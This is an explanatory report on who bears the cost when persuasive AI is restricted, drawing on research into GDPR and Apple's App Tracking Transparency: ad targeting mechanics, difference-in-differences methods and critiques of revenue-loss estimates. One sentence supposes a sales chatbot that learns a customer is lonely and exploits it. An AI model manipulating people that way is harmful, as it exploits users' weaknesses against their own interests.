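# Who pays when persuasive AI is restricted: lessons from GDPR and Apple's App Tracking Transparency

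## The two privacy rules and the question of who pays

Persuasive AI is software, such as a sales chatbot, that businesses use to change what people believe, want or buy. Some of that persuasion is manipulative, and a regulator who wants to curb it has to work out who will bear the cost of the rule. It may not be the company that the rule binds. A shop that loses a selling technique may sell less, or it may pay more to find each customer and raise its prices. A large platform may lose revenue, or it may take business from smaller rivals that cope less well with the rule.

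The closest large-scale evidence comes from two privacy rules that suddenly made online advertising less precise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law in force since May 2018, requires a legal basis, often consent, for using personal data. Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT), in place since April 2021, requires apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Both rules show how the effects of a restriction on selling spread through a market, although neither was about AI, and losing data differs from losing a persuasive technique.

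### How a tracked advertisement worked

Before App Tracking Transparency (ATT), every iPhone carried an "identifier for advertisers", or IDFA. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a random, unique identifier that the operating system provides to apps. All the apps on a phone saw the same identifier, so companies could use it to combine records they had collected separately. For example, a running app could send Meta a woman's identifier along with the fact that she ran three times a week. Meta, which owns Instagram, had the same identifier from the Instagram app, so it could link her running to her Instagram account.

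When the shop bought its advertisement, it could ask Meta to aim for clicks, which Meta could count itself, or for purchases, which happened in the shop's app, where Meta could not see them. Suppose it chose purchases. Meta showed the advertisement to the runner, who tapped it and bought a pair for €80 in the shop's app. The app then reported the sale to Meta with her IDFA, which Meta used to match the sale to the advertisement she had seen. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence with a Nike shoe.

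That report is an example of offsite data, which records what a user does outside the platform that shows the advertisement. Meta could use it to tell the shop which advertisements had led to sales, so that the shop knew where to spend more. Meta's software could also use it to compare people who had bought with people who had seen the advertisement and not bought, and then show the next advertisements to users who resembled the buyers. This let a shop with no brand and few customers reach strangers who were likely to want its shoes. On websites, cookies (small files that a site stores in the visitor's browser) served much the same purpose as the IDFA.

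### What each rule changed

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified, including by an online identifier. "Processing" covers collecting, combining, using and sharing such data. Every step of the shoe sale therefore falls under the law, and each needs one of six legal bases. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, identifies three that matter to most firms: consent, a contract with the person, and the firm's "legitimate interest". The shop can rely on its contract to process the runner's address, because it needs the address to deliver the shoes. It doesn't need to tell Meta about the purchase to deliver them, so it needs another legal basis for sharing that information.

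Consent under GDPR has to be an affirmative act. A pre-ticked box does not count, withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, and the firm must list the outside companies that will receive the data. Legitimate interest looked easier to rely on, because the regulation's preamble accepts that direct marketing may qualify. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that option only in July 2023, in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt*, a case about a social network that links data from other sites and apps to its users' accounts. The network may rely on its contract with users only if the linking is objectively indispensable to the service. It may rely on legitimate interest only if it has told users what that interest is, the processing is strictly necessary, and users' rights do not outweigh it. Firms will struggle to meet either test for advertising, so consent is the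 safest basis.

ATT works on the phone itself. Apple's *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, a 2022 video for developers, defines tracking as linking data from an app with data from other companies' apps, websites or offline properties to target or measure advertising. Sharing data with a data broker also counts. Before doing any of this, an app must show a prompt, which originally read "Allow [app name] to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites?" If the user refuses, the phone returns zeros in place of the IDFA. The developer may not use an email address instead, even a scrambled one, or withhold features from people who refuse. Press reports and analytics firms that Aridor and colleagues cite put the refusal rate at roughly 80 to 85 per cent.

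Much advertising does not require Apple's tracking prompt. In Apple's video, a fictional app called Pal About records that a user searches for waffles and later shows her an advertisement for a breakfast place. It needs no permission because all the data come from the company's own app. Apps may also show contextual advertisements, which depend on what is on the screen rather than who is looking at it.

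| Step in the shoe sale | Under GDPR | Under ATT, if the user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The running app sends Meta her activity | Both companies need a legal basis, in practice usually consent | The IDFA reads as zeros, and Apple forbids other ways of linking the data |
| Meta chooses her for the advertisement | Meta needs a legal basis for using her data | Meta may still use what she does in its own apps |
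| The shop reports the sale | The shop needs a legal basis and must tell her who receives the data | Meta cannot match the sale to the advertisement |
| Meta looks for similar buyers | Meta needs a legal basis for the profiling | Meta has fewer confirmed buyers to learn from |

After ATT, Meta filled the gap in its records by using statistical estimates in place of observed purchases for users who had opted out, as Aridor and colleagues describe. Any measured effect of ATT therefore already reflects Meta's efforts to make up for the missing data.

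### Why the differences matter for evidence

GDPR is public law. It binds organisations in the EU that process personal data, as well as firms elsewhere that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and it applies on every kind of device. National authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. ATT is a condition that Apple, a private company, sets for apps in its App Store, and it applies only on Apple devices.

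GDPR also changed many things at once. Firms had to audit their use of data, answer requests for access and deletion, and report breaches within 72 hours. If a firm's profits fell after May 2018, the cause may have been worse targeting, the expense of compliance, or both. ATT required little paperwork, so its effects are closer to those of losing data alone.

The consent screens also differed. Under GDPR each website designed its own, and design influences how many people agree. Apple fixed the design of the ATT prompt and left developers a short space to explain their request, so for five years users everywhere saw essentially the same question. That has now ended in the EU. The Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, took the preliminary view that Apple held other companies' apps to stricter rules than its own. Apple closed the case in August 2026 with commitments that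 run for seven years, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) describes the new prompt, which refers to "linking" activity instead of tracking and has a refusal button that reads "Reject". It is the only version available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and is optional in the rest of the EU. Apps throughout the EU may also ask again a year after the last answer. The change arrived with iOS 27.2 in October 2026 (Tsai, 2026, *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*), so research on ATT's early years concerns the original prompt.

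Compliance is the difference between GDPR and ATT that most affects how to interpret the estimates. In a survey that Johnson cites, a majority of firms reported that they were not compliant when GDPR's deadline arrived, and regulators did not fine websites and their advertising-technology suppliers until the end of 2020. Estimates of GDPR's effect therefore depend on how far firms obeyed it, and a small effect may only mean that few did. Apple, by contrast, controlled the IDFA and could switch it off. Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change and found some that computed a substitute identifier from the device's characteristics, which Apple bans, so Aridor and colleagues' description of ATT as free of compliance issues is a little too strong.

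### Targeting, persuasion and manipulation

Targeting means using data about people to choose who sees a message. Persuasion means using a message to change what a person believes, wants or does. Manipulation means influencing a person by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, in a way they would reject if they understood it.

The shoe shop is targeting when it pays Meta to show runners a plain picture of a shoe. It is persuading when it tells anyone who opens its app why a wider sole is more comfortable. It is manipulating when it says "only two pairs left" while it has four hundred in the warehouse, and it can do this without any personal data.

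Both privacy rules restricted targeting but not persuasive content. The day after ATT took effect, the shop could still run the same ad, including its false stock claim. Consumer-protection law might stop that claim, but GDPR and ATT don't address it. ATT changed who saw the ad and how well the shop could tell whether it had worked. Under GDPR, a firm also needs a legal basis to use personal data to write a different message for each reader, but GDPR doesn't limit how much pressure the message may put on the reader. A chatbot that learns during a conversation that a customer is lonely, and exploits it, would not need another company's data, so a rule built like ATT would not cover it.

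### Incidence, transfers and losses

Incidence refers to who ultimately bears a rule's costs or receives its gains, which may not be those who must comply with it. ATT binds app developers, but suppose it raises the amount the shoe shop must spend on advertising to win a customer from €15 to €20. The shop may absorb the extra €5. It may instead raise its price by €3, so that its customers pay most of the increase, or Meta may have to cut its advertising rates to keep the shop's business. In general, whoever has the fewest alternatives bears the largest share of the cost.

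A business can lose money without society as a whole losing anything. Suppose a shop spends €60 to buy and deliver a pair of shoes, and sells them for €80 to a runner who would have paid up to €90. The sale leaves the shop €20 better off and the runner €10 better off. Now suppose a rule keeps the shop's advertisement from reaching her. If she buys an equally good pair at the same price from another shop with the same costs, the first shop loses €20 and the second gains €20. This is a transfer, because the total is unchanged. If she buys nothing, nobody receives the €30 of combined benefit, and that is a loss to society. The first shop's accounts look the same in both cases, with €80 less in sales.

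Manipulation changes the total again. Suppose the false stock claim caused the sale, and the shoes are worth only €50 to the buyer when she isn't misled. The sale leaves her €30 worse off and the shop €20 better off, a combined loss of €10. A rule that prevents the sale costs the shop €20 but leaves society €10 better off.

The same distinction applies to the expenses a rule imposes on firms. A fine transfers money from a firm to the government, but the hours a lawyer spends drafting a consent form are a real cost, because the lawyer could have spent them on something else.

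### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Nobody can observe the same shop in the summer of 2021 both with and without ATT, and comparing its sales before and after would mix the effect of ATT with that of the pandemic, which was disrupting online shopping in the same months. Economists therefore look for a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some people or firms more than others, so that comparing them shows its effect. ATT fits this description because shoe shops did not choose it and differed in their exposure to it, meaning how much they had depended on what the rule took away. Some found most of their customers through Meta, while others relied on regular customers and search engines.

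Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the more affected group with the change in the less affected group. Here are invented figures for average monthly sales, in thousands of euros:

| | Before ATT | After ATT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops that relied heavily on Meta | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Shops that relied little on Meta | 80 | 84 | +4 |

The estimated effect is −10 − 4 = −14, or a loss of €14,000 a month in sales for each heavily reliant shop. A plain before-and-after comparison would have given −10 and missed that sales were otherwise rising. Comparing the two groups only after ATT would have made reliance on Meta look like an advantage of €6,000 a month. In percentage terms, the changes are −10% and +5%, so the estimated effect is −15 percentage points. The euro and percentage estimates rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without ATT,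 so it matters which one a study uses.

The figure of −14 is correct only if the heavily reliant shops would also have gained 4 without ATT, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. They cannot test it directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together in the months before the rule. Johnson adds the condition that the rule must not affect the comparison group. Difference-in-differences understates the damage if the less reliant shops also lost sales to ATT, and overstates it if they gained customers from the heavily reliant shops. For example, if the two groups are the same size and one €80 purchase moves from a heavily reliant shop to a less reliant one, the first group's sales fall by €80 and the second's rise by €80. The method then records a gap of €160, twice the amount that moved, although total sales have not changed.

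A clean comparison group for GDPR is hard to find. The law took effect across the whole EU at once, it applies to a Canadian shop that ships to EU customers, and some international firms adopted their new practices worldwide. Its starting point is also unclear, because the EU passed the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, and firms adapted at different times in between and afterwards. ATT has a clearer start date, though users installed the update over several months. It also doesn't apply to Android phones, but they are an imperfect comparison group. Kollnig and colleagues cite reports that marketing companies moved advertising budgets from the iPhone to Android.

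## How to measure what sellers lose when targeting gets worse

The most detailed estimate of what ATT cost sellers comes from Aridor and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2025). They first tested whether advertisements on Meta became less effective, then checked whether sellers moved their budgets elsewhere, and finally estimated how much revenue the most exposed shops lost. The order matters because a shop loses little from worse advertisements if it can reach the same buyers another way, and a fall in revenue is weak evidence that ATT hurt the shop unless its advertising also got worse.

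### The effect on advertisements

An anonymous analytics company supplied weekly records of advertising on Meta, Google and TikTok from September 2020 to October 2022. The final version of the study uses data from 1,221 e-commerce companies in this panel, according to University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025).

Aridor and colleagues used clicks to measure what sellers lost, because Meta could still count clicks after ATT. The more obvious measure is what an advertiser pays for each sale. In these records, the cost per purchase recorded by Meta rose by about 50 per cent after ATT, but it would have risen even if sales had stayed the same, because ATT hid purchases from Meta.

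The study compared campaigns that aimed for purchases, known as conversion campaigns, with click campaigns by the same advertisers, which did not need offsite data. This comparison removes differences between companies and the effects of any change Meta made to all campaigns. The click rates of the two kinds moved together before ATT. Afterwards, the rate for conversion campaigns fell by 0.0052 relative to click campaigns, from a starting level of 0.014. This 37 per cent reduction means about five fewer clicks for every thousand times Meta showed the advertisement.

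Advertisers kept nearly all their Meta spending in conversion campaigns after ATT, which makes it less likely that they produced the gap by moving their best advertisements into click campaigns. Conversion campaigns made up 95.7 per cent of spending before ATT and 95.0 per cent after, according to the paper's *Online Appendix*.

The 37 per cent figure is a gap between conversion campaigns and click campaigns, and the fall in clicks was smaller. The first version of the study, Aridor and Che's *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024), found that the click rate of conversion campaigns fell by 7.7 per cent after ATT. The two figures may cover somewhat different advertisers, but together they suggest that much of the gap came from click campaigns doing better. If they did better because Meta's software was improving in general, the comparison is fair, because conversion campaigns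 would also have improved without ATT. If they did better because weakened conversion campaigns competed less for the same users, the comparison exaggerates the damage. Click campaigns are also a small comparison group, with only about 2 per cent of spending.

### Where the budgets went

Advertisers in the panel spent about three quarters of their online budgets on Meta before ATT. Among those most reliant on Meta, its share of spending then fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to the other advertisers, while Google's rose by 4.8 points and TikTok's barely changed. Moving spending to Google made sense because the sales it recorded from its ads did not fall comparably.

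The shift is small for a channel that appeared to have become much worse. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency*, a policy article on these results, concludes that advertising networks are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a shop that sells an unfamiliar product can't easily use search advertising, because people don't search for products they have never heard of. But advertisers would also have stayed if Meta's advertisements had lost less value than the 37 per cent suggests. Budget data can't show which explanation is right, so the third step looks at revenue.

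### The effect on revenue

The revenue data came from Grips Intelligence, a company that sells market analysis to online retailers. Its records come from Google Analytics, which each shop uses to log its own visits and sales, so ATT did not distort them. The final version of the paper uses data from 773 shops. One of its five authors, Maximilian Kaiser, is Grips's Director of Data Science. The company also promoted the result on its website, in *Apple's ATT Slashes E-Commerce Revenue by 37%* (Fetto, 2024), next to an invitation to book a demonstration. These commercial ties are a good reason to repeat the analysis on someone else's data, though they don't make the figures wrong.

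The team measured each shop's exposure as the share of its revenue in the year before ATT that came from visits starting on Facebook or Instagram. They split the shops at the median exposure and compared how revenue changed in the two halves from 12 months before ATT to 18 months after.

The calculation uses the logarithm of revenue, so it measures proportional changes and gives every shop the same weight, whether it sells €10,000 a month or €10 million. An estimate β corresponds to a proportional change of exp(β) − 1. The main estimate in the June 2024 draft is −0.463, which means that revenue at the more exposed shops fell by 37 per cent relative to the others (exp(−0.463) − 1 = −0.37). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 13 per cent to a fall of 54 per cent.

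The same formula turns the draft's other estimates into percentages:

| Comparison in the June 2024 draft | Relative change in revenue |
|---|---|
| High against low reliance on Meta, all 18 months | −37% |
| The same, first months only | −13% (could be chance) |
| The same, from the fourth month on | −39% |
| The same, allowing each product category its own trend | −33% |
| High against low share of revenue from Apple devices | −41% |
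| High against low reliance on Meta, smaller shops | −68% |
| High against low reliance on Meta, larger shops | +17% (could be chance) |

The draft's abstract gave the loss as 39 per cent, which matches the estimate for the fourth month onwards but does not follow from the main one. Aridor and colleagues changed the figure to 37 per cent in a later abstract and left the rest of the sentence as it was, so they were probably correcting an error. In another revision, they added that the decline was relative to firms that depended less on Meta.

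The published abstract replaces the single figure with a range of 8 to 40 per cent, which the team obtained with "a variety of methods". UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* attributes the 37 per cent figure to splitting shops by their reliance on Meta, and the figure of about 40 per cent to splitting them by their reliance on Apple devices. The abstract does not identify the method that gives 8 per cent. Citations of the study should include the whole range, because the choice of method can change the answer by a factor of five. According to the University of Hamburg's summary, France's competition authority, which fined Apple €150 million over ATT, used the findings to reject Apple's argument that advertisers had not suffered.

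Shopify data from 222 of the advertisers shows which sales disappeared. Shopify's software runs online shops and recognises returning buyers by their email address or phone number, so its records can separate new customers from returning ones. The advertisers that relied most on Meta received 28.5 per cent fewer orders from new customers than the others. Their orders from returning customers fell by an estimated 14 per cent, but that could be chance. Worse targeting would produce this pattern, because a shop can contact its past customers directly but needs help to find new ones.

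### Experiments on Meta

An experiment avoids the problem of finding comparable shops. Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and Moakler ran large field experiments with internal access to Meta for *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, published in *Marketing Science*. According to Aridor and colleagues, the experiments compared ads that Meta aimed at likely buyers using offsite data with ads that it aimed at likely clickers without that data. Removing the data raised the median cost per incremental customer by 37 per cent, and the effects were especially large for small businesses.

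An incremental customer is someone who would not have bought without the advertisement. Counting incremental customers is a better measure than counting clicks, because some people who click would have bought anyway and others never buy.

The experiment probably overstates what ATT did to any one advertiser. After ATT, Meta kept targeting likely buyers by using estimated purchases, whereas the experiment targeted likely clickers instead. The experiment also held the rest of the market fixed, so it could not show what happens when thousands of advertisers move their budgets at once and ad prices change. Meta had an interest in the result because it stood to lose from ATT, and nobody can rerun the experiment without its cooperation.

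Three separate results in this research happen to be 37 per cent:

| What changed by 37% | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate of conversion campaigns (down) | Click campaigns by the same advertisers | Aridor and colleagues |
| Median cost per incremental customer (up) | Advertisements that used offsite data | Wernerfelt and colleagues |
| Revenue of shops that relied more on Meta (down) | Shops that relied less on Meta | Aridor and colleagues |

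None of them confirms another. If each customer costs 37 per cent more, for example, a fixed budget buys 27 per cent fewer customers (1 ÷ 1.37 = 0.73). The effect on revenue depends on the share of the shop's sales that comes from new customers it finds through Meta.

### Why small sellers depend more on targeting

Both the experiments and the sales records indicate that small sellers lose more. Aridor and Che suggest that small advertisers leave less data on Meta's own platform. Suppose a large shop makes 10,000 sales a month through Meta and a small one makes 50. If half of each shop's sales are on iPhones and 80 per cent of iPhone users refuse tracking, Meta can still match 6,000 buyers to the large shop's advertisements but only 30 to the small shop's. Both shops have lost the same proportion of their data. Meta's software still has plenty to learn from with 6,000 buyers, but it is much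 harder to work out what buyers have in common from only 30.

Large shops also have more sales that don't depend on targeting, because people know their names, go straight to their websites and come back. A new shop has to find nearly all its customers among strangers, and it has few alternatives when the price of finding them rises. Donati and Fong (2025), in *Why a TikTok Ban Would Boost Meta's Ad Prices*, observed this when TikTok briefly went offline in January 2025. Advertisers turned to Meta, but small businesses were less able to switch and lost out.

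The size of small shops' extra loss is less certain. The June 2024 draft implies 68 per cent relative to less exposed small shops, while Smith Brain Trust's *Small Businesses Take Big Hit from Apple's Privacy Regulation* (2024) reports 60 per cent and Fetto reports 40 per cent. "Small" here means below-median revenue before ATT. The median shop in the draft took about $359,000 a month, so the group includes companies with sales of several million dollars a year.

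### Whether the revenue estimate is plausible

Most of the measured 37 per cent loss is growth that the more exposed shops missed, rather than a fall in their existing sales. The *Online Appendix* plots the revenue of both groups, which grew at nearly the same pace before ATT. Afterwards the less exposed shops kept growing and the more exposed ones levelled off. If typical revenue at the more exposed shops had stayed exactly flat, a gap of 37 per cent would mean that revenue at the others had grown by 59 per cent, since 100 is 37 per cent less than 159.

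Some of the less exposed shops' growth may have come from sales that the exposed shops lost. In the extreme case, where the two groups are the same size and every sale lost by one goes to the other, a gap of 37 per cent would mean that one group lost 23 per cent and the other gained 23 per cent. The shops in the study compete with thousands of others, so probably far fewer sales moved between the two groups. In the other direction, Aridor and Che found that prices for Google's search advertising rose after ATT, which would have hurt shops that relied on Google and made the gap too small.

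A bigger difficulty is that Meta accounted for very little of these shops' recorded revenue. In the June 2024 draft, its share was about 1 per cent for the median shop and 4 per cent on average. Even if the less exposed half got nothing from Meta, the more exposed half averaged at most 8 per cent, so losing all those sales would have cost them far less than the estimated 37 per cent of revenue. Apple devices, the only ones that ATT covers, brought in about a quarter of revenue on average, so the estimated loss is larger than everything the average shop sold to Apple users.

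Part of the answer is that Google Analytics credits each sale to the last link the buyer followed. If a runner discovers a shoe on Instagram, then later searches for the shop on a laptop and buys it, Google gets the credit instead of Meta. Such cases may be common, since more than half of these shops' revenue came from desktop computers. The shops' real dependence on Meta must have been higher than 1 per cent, perhaps many times higher.

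Even so, by the experiments' median figure, a shop that found all its customers through Meta would lose 27 per cent of them if it kept its budget the same. Undercounting alone therefore cannot explain a larger loss. The shop would also have to cut its budget or miss out on repeat orders from the customers it never found.

Thin margins could lead a shop to stop advertising to new customers. The shoe shop in the earlier example earns €20 on a pair before advertising and pays Meta €15 to win a customer. If that cost rises by 37 per cent, to €20.55, the shop loses money on each new customer who buys only once. It would do better to stop these ads, even though it would lose all the sales they bring in. This may well have happened to young brands that relied on Instagram advertising, but it seems unlikely for the typical shop in the sample.

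The main rival explanation is the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping. The comparison begins in April 2020, so the whole "before" period falls within the boom. The two groups grew together during those months, but that does not show they would have slowed down together when physical shops reopened. Brands that found their customers on social media may have had more to lose then, even without ATT. In the Smith Brain Trust article, co-author Daniel McCarthy argues the reverse, that economists blamed the return to normal for troubles that ATT had partly caused.

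The timing gives McCarthy some support. The cost of a recorded sale on Meta jumped about six weeks after ATT's launch, just as Apple began urging people to install the update. The revenue estimate also falls only from 37 to 33 per cent when each product category is allowed its own trend, so a slump in one category, such as fashion, cannot explain most of it. Starting the comparison in 2019, before the pandemic, would help settle the matter, and Grips holds data for that year. Comparing sales to iPhone and Android users in the same shop would also help, because the reopening of physical shops should have affected both groups similarly.

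Another reason for doubt is that the number of orders fell by 21 per cent in the draft, much less than revenue. This implies that the average order at exposed shops shrank by about a fifth relative to the other shops. Worse targeting explains why fewer new customers arrive, but not why those who do spend so much less. Aridor and Che found no change in average order value in the Shopify records.

Small shops that depended on Meta probably lost a substantial number of new customers because of ATT. The experiments, click rates and Shopify orders all point to a loss. The evidence that a typical exposed shop lost 37 per cent is much weaker. A figure near the bottom of the published range fits better with how little these shops sold through Meta.

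### Errors to look for in any estimate

A revenue gap between advertisers does not show how much advertisers lost overall. The Smith Brain Trust article reports a 37 per cent decrease in revenue "for all advertisers", but the study only compares advertisers with one another. UCLA Anderson Review makes a different claim, that revenue growth declined by 37 per cent. If a shop's growth slows from 10 per cent a year to 6.3 per cent, its growth has fallen by 37 per cent, but its revenue after a year is only about 3 per cent lower than it would have been.

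The average change in sales across shops can differ greatly from the change in their total sales. Suppose one shop's monthly revenue falls from €10,000 to €1,000 while another's rises from €1 million to €1.1 million. The average change in log revenue is equivalent to a fall of 67 per cent, yet the shops' combined revenue rises by 9 per cent. The draft's results show a somewhat similar pattern, with a very large loss among small shops and no clear loss among large ones, which make most of the sales. A regulator therefore can't estimate the total loss by multiplying total online sales by 37 per cent.

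Grips began with 1,807 shops that were still sharing data in December 2023 and kept the 773 with complete records, so the sample excludes shops that had closed by then. If ATT drove exposed shops out of business, the study understates the harm. A study of a new rule should keep failed firms in the sample and record their sales as zero.

Controlling for something that the rule changed can hide part of the rule's effect. In the Shopify data, shops that relied heavily on Meta lost about 21 per cent of revenue relative to the others, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Comparing shops with the same advertising spending reduced the estimate to 14 per cent, which could have been due to chance. This does not refute the original result, because some shops spent less on advertising after ATT made it less effective, and the smaller estimate leaves out that part of ATT's effect.

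Treating lost revenue as lost profit can overstate what a seller loses. When the shoe shop sells one pair fewer, its revenue falls by €80, but it saves the €60 that the shoes and delivery would have cost and the €15 that it used to pay Meta for the customer. Its profit therefore falls by €5.

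## How to separate compliance costs from lost targeting

GDPR imposed compliance costs and also reduced firms' access to data, so either could explain a fall in profits after May 2018. The remedy depends on the cause. If paperwork caused most of the fall, a regulator can offer small firms templates and lighter record-keeping without weakening the protection. If lost data caused most of it, simpler forms won't help much, and the regulator can relieve firms only by allowing some of the data use the rule was meant to stop.

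### What each cost does to a firm

Suppose a small shoe shop sells 2,500 pairs a year and a large one sells 250,000, and each earns €5 a pair after paying for the shoes, delivery and advertising. With invented costs, a privacy rule might affect them like this:

| New cost | Small shop, profit €12,500 | Large shop, profit €1.25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice and a consent system, €3,000 per shop | −24% | −0.24% |
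| Security and customers' data requests, €0.20 a pair | −4% | −4% |
| Less precise advertising, €1 a pair | −20% | −20% |

The first cost is fixed, so it weighs a hundred times more heavily on the small shop. Real compliance costs are partly fixed. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in which these costs range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest firms. The largest firms pay about 40 times as much, but many of them are far more than 40 times as big.

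Heavier losses among small firms could come from compliance costs or from worse targeting, which also hurts small sellers more, as the research on Meta showed. Changes in sales, the type of expense that rises and the timing of the loss are better clues to the cause than firm size.

### Profits and sales

Compliance costs reduce profits but don't necessarily reduce sales, whereas worse advertising should reduce both. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used this difference to study 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries between 2011 and 2020. For each industry in each country, they measured exposure to GDPR as the share of output sold to EU consumers in 2010. Their main sample leaves out EU companies, because a slump in Europe could otherwise look like an effect of GDPR.

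Frey and Presidente found that GDPR had no significant effect on profits or sales across all industries. Among technology firms, those with high exposure lost 2.1 per cent of their profits, while their sales did not change measurably. Non-recurring expenses rose by about 23 per cent and wage bills by about 11 per cent, but ordinary operating expenses did not rise significantly. The loss of profit first appeared in 2017, when firms were preparing for the deadline, and was no longer significant from 2019. Frey and Presidente conclude that GDPR hurt firms mainly through one-off compliance costs.

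Firms in industries that imported more technology from EU suppliers lost 2.2 per cent of their profits, which suggests that the suppliers passed some of their own costs on to customers around the world.

The evidence fits compliance costs well but does not exclude lost targeting. A shop that pays more to win each customer can keep its sales and still lose profit. For a technology firm with €100 million in sales and €90 million in costs, a 2.1 per cent fall in profits is €210,000, or about 0.2 per cent of its costs. The estimate for operating expenses has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, so a €210,000 increase in advertising costs could easily go unnoticed. The wage result is also puzzling, because wages are normally part of operating expenses. Fewer than half as many observations include wages as include operating expenses, so the two results may describe different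 firms.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), the first version of the research, reported larger losses, with profits falling 8 per cent and sales 2 per cent across all industries. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large ones showed no significant loss. That version included EU companies and counted sales to businesses as exposure to GDPR, although the regulation mainly concerns data about individuals. The 2024 version corrected for both and controlled for demand in the EU, so its smaller figures should replace the earlier ones. It still found a heavier burden on small firms when it measured size by employees or assets, but not by sales. Its database also contains too few small firms to settle the question.

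*Value of Data to U.S. Public Firms* (Liu, 2024) found that, among 2,371 listed American companies, those with larger legal departments cut their data processing by 11 per cent relative to the others after GDPR, and their sales fell by 1.2 per cent. If the lost data caused the whole fall, each 1 per cent cut in processing reduced sales by 0.11 per cent. That assumption is doubtful, because companies with many lawyers may differ in other ways, and cautious lawyers can delay a product without affecting its data.

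### The cost of using data

Demirer and colleagues studied how firms used data rather than how much they earned. Using monthly customer records from a large cloud-computing company, they compared firms that used data centres only in Europe with firms in the same industries that used only American ones. Few firms in the American group are likely to have had EU customers, so they make a cleaner comparison group than most.

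European firms stored about 12 per cent less data than the American firms in the first year after GDPR and 23 per cent less in the second. Their use of computing fell by 14 per cent in the second year. These percentages are converted from estimated log differences of −0.13, −0.26 and −0.15.

To convert this behaviour into a cost, the team first estimated how firms respond when cloud prices change. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far firms shift from data towards computing when data become relatively more expensive. The team estimated it at between 0.32 and 0.44, which means firms find it hard to replace one with the other. The team then treated GDPR as a surcharge, λ, on the price of data. With cloud prices and technology unchanged, the surcharge multiplies a firm's ratio of computing to data by (1 + λ)^σ. For example, if σ is 0.4 and a firm holds 8 per cent less data for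 each hour of computing, it behaves as if data had become 23 per cent more expensive, because (1 ÷ 0.92)^(1 ÷ 0.4) = 1.23.

The average surcharge was 22.4 per cent. Its effect on total costs is much smaller:

| Estimate by Demirer and colleagues | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of information (data and computing together) | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
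| Information as a share of total costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in variable production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Data make up only 23 per cent of what firms spend on data and computing, and that spending is a small part of their budgets. For software firms, 5.3 per cent of 11.8 per cent is roughly the 0.62 per cent in the last row. The shares of total costs come from industry surveys, so the last row is less certain than the first. These small percentages still add up to about €18 billion a year across the EU industries studied.

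The surcharge includes compliance costs that grow with the amount of data a firm holds, such as security, customers' requests and the risk of a fine after a breach. It excludes fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, which doesn't depend on how much data the firm has. If GDPR made data less useful, that would also appear as a higher price, so the method can't fully separate compliance costs from lost value. The method also doesn't measure the sales a shop loses when its advertisement reaches the wrong people.

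The surcharge was 29 per cent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 per cent for the largest fifth. Small firms paid more for each unit of data, on top of any fixed costs. The profit loss faded within about a year, but the reduction in data kept growing. Data can remain more expensive to hold even after a firm has finished paying for its new consent system.

### Consumers who disappear from the data

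How much targeting a firm loses under a consent rule depends on who refuses. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studies an intermediary that places advertisements on travel agencies' websites. It uses cookies to recognise visitors, predicts who is unlikely to buy from the agency they are visiting, and shows those people advertisements for its competitors. Visitors who refused consent under GDPR disappeared from its records. The number of cookies it saw in major European countries fell by 12.5 per cent relative to countries not covered by GDPR.

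The remaining visitors were easier to track. The share of identifiers that a website saw repeatedly over a given period rose by 8 per cent. One explanation is that many people who refused consent had already been deleting cookies or browsing in private mode. Suppose a woman looks for a hotel on five days and deletes her cookies each night. Before GDPR, the intermediary recorded her as five people who each visited once. When she refuses consent, those five records disappear, so a larger share of the remaining records belongs to people it can recognise again. A second explanation is that occasional visitors trust a website less and refuse more often.

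Together, the two percentages imply that the number of repeatedly seen identifiers fell by only about 5.5 per cent (0.875 × 1.08 = 0.945). A disproportionate share of the records the intermediary lost had been of little use.

Clicks and advertising revenue dropped immediately after GDPR. Advertisers then bid more for the remaining visitors, which offset part of the loss. The researchers think advertisers had previously missed some sales because visitors deleted their cookies. If someone clicked on a hotel's advertisement on Monday, deleted her cookies, and booked on Friday under a new identifier, the hotel would have thought the click hadn't led to a booking. Once such cases left the data, the average click looked more valuable. The overall fall in revenue was not statistically significant, and the intermediary's predictions of who would buy did not get significantly worse.

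This offset probably depends on most people staying in the data. Most users refused tracking under ATT, and so many refusals cannot have removed only the least useful records. Because the two rules removed very different amounts of data, a regulator can't use ATT's effect on a seller as the share of GDPR's effect caused by lost data and attribute the rest to compliance.

### Recorded activity and real activity

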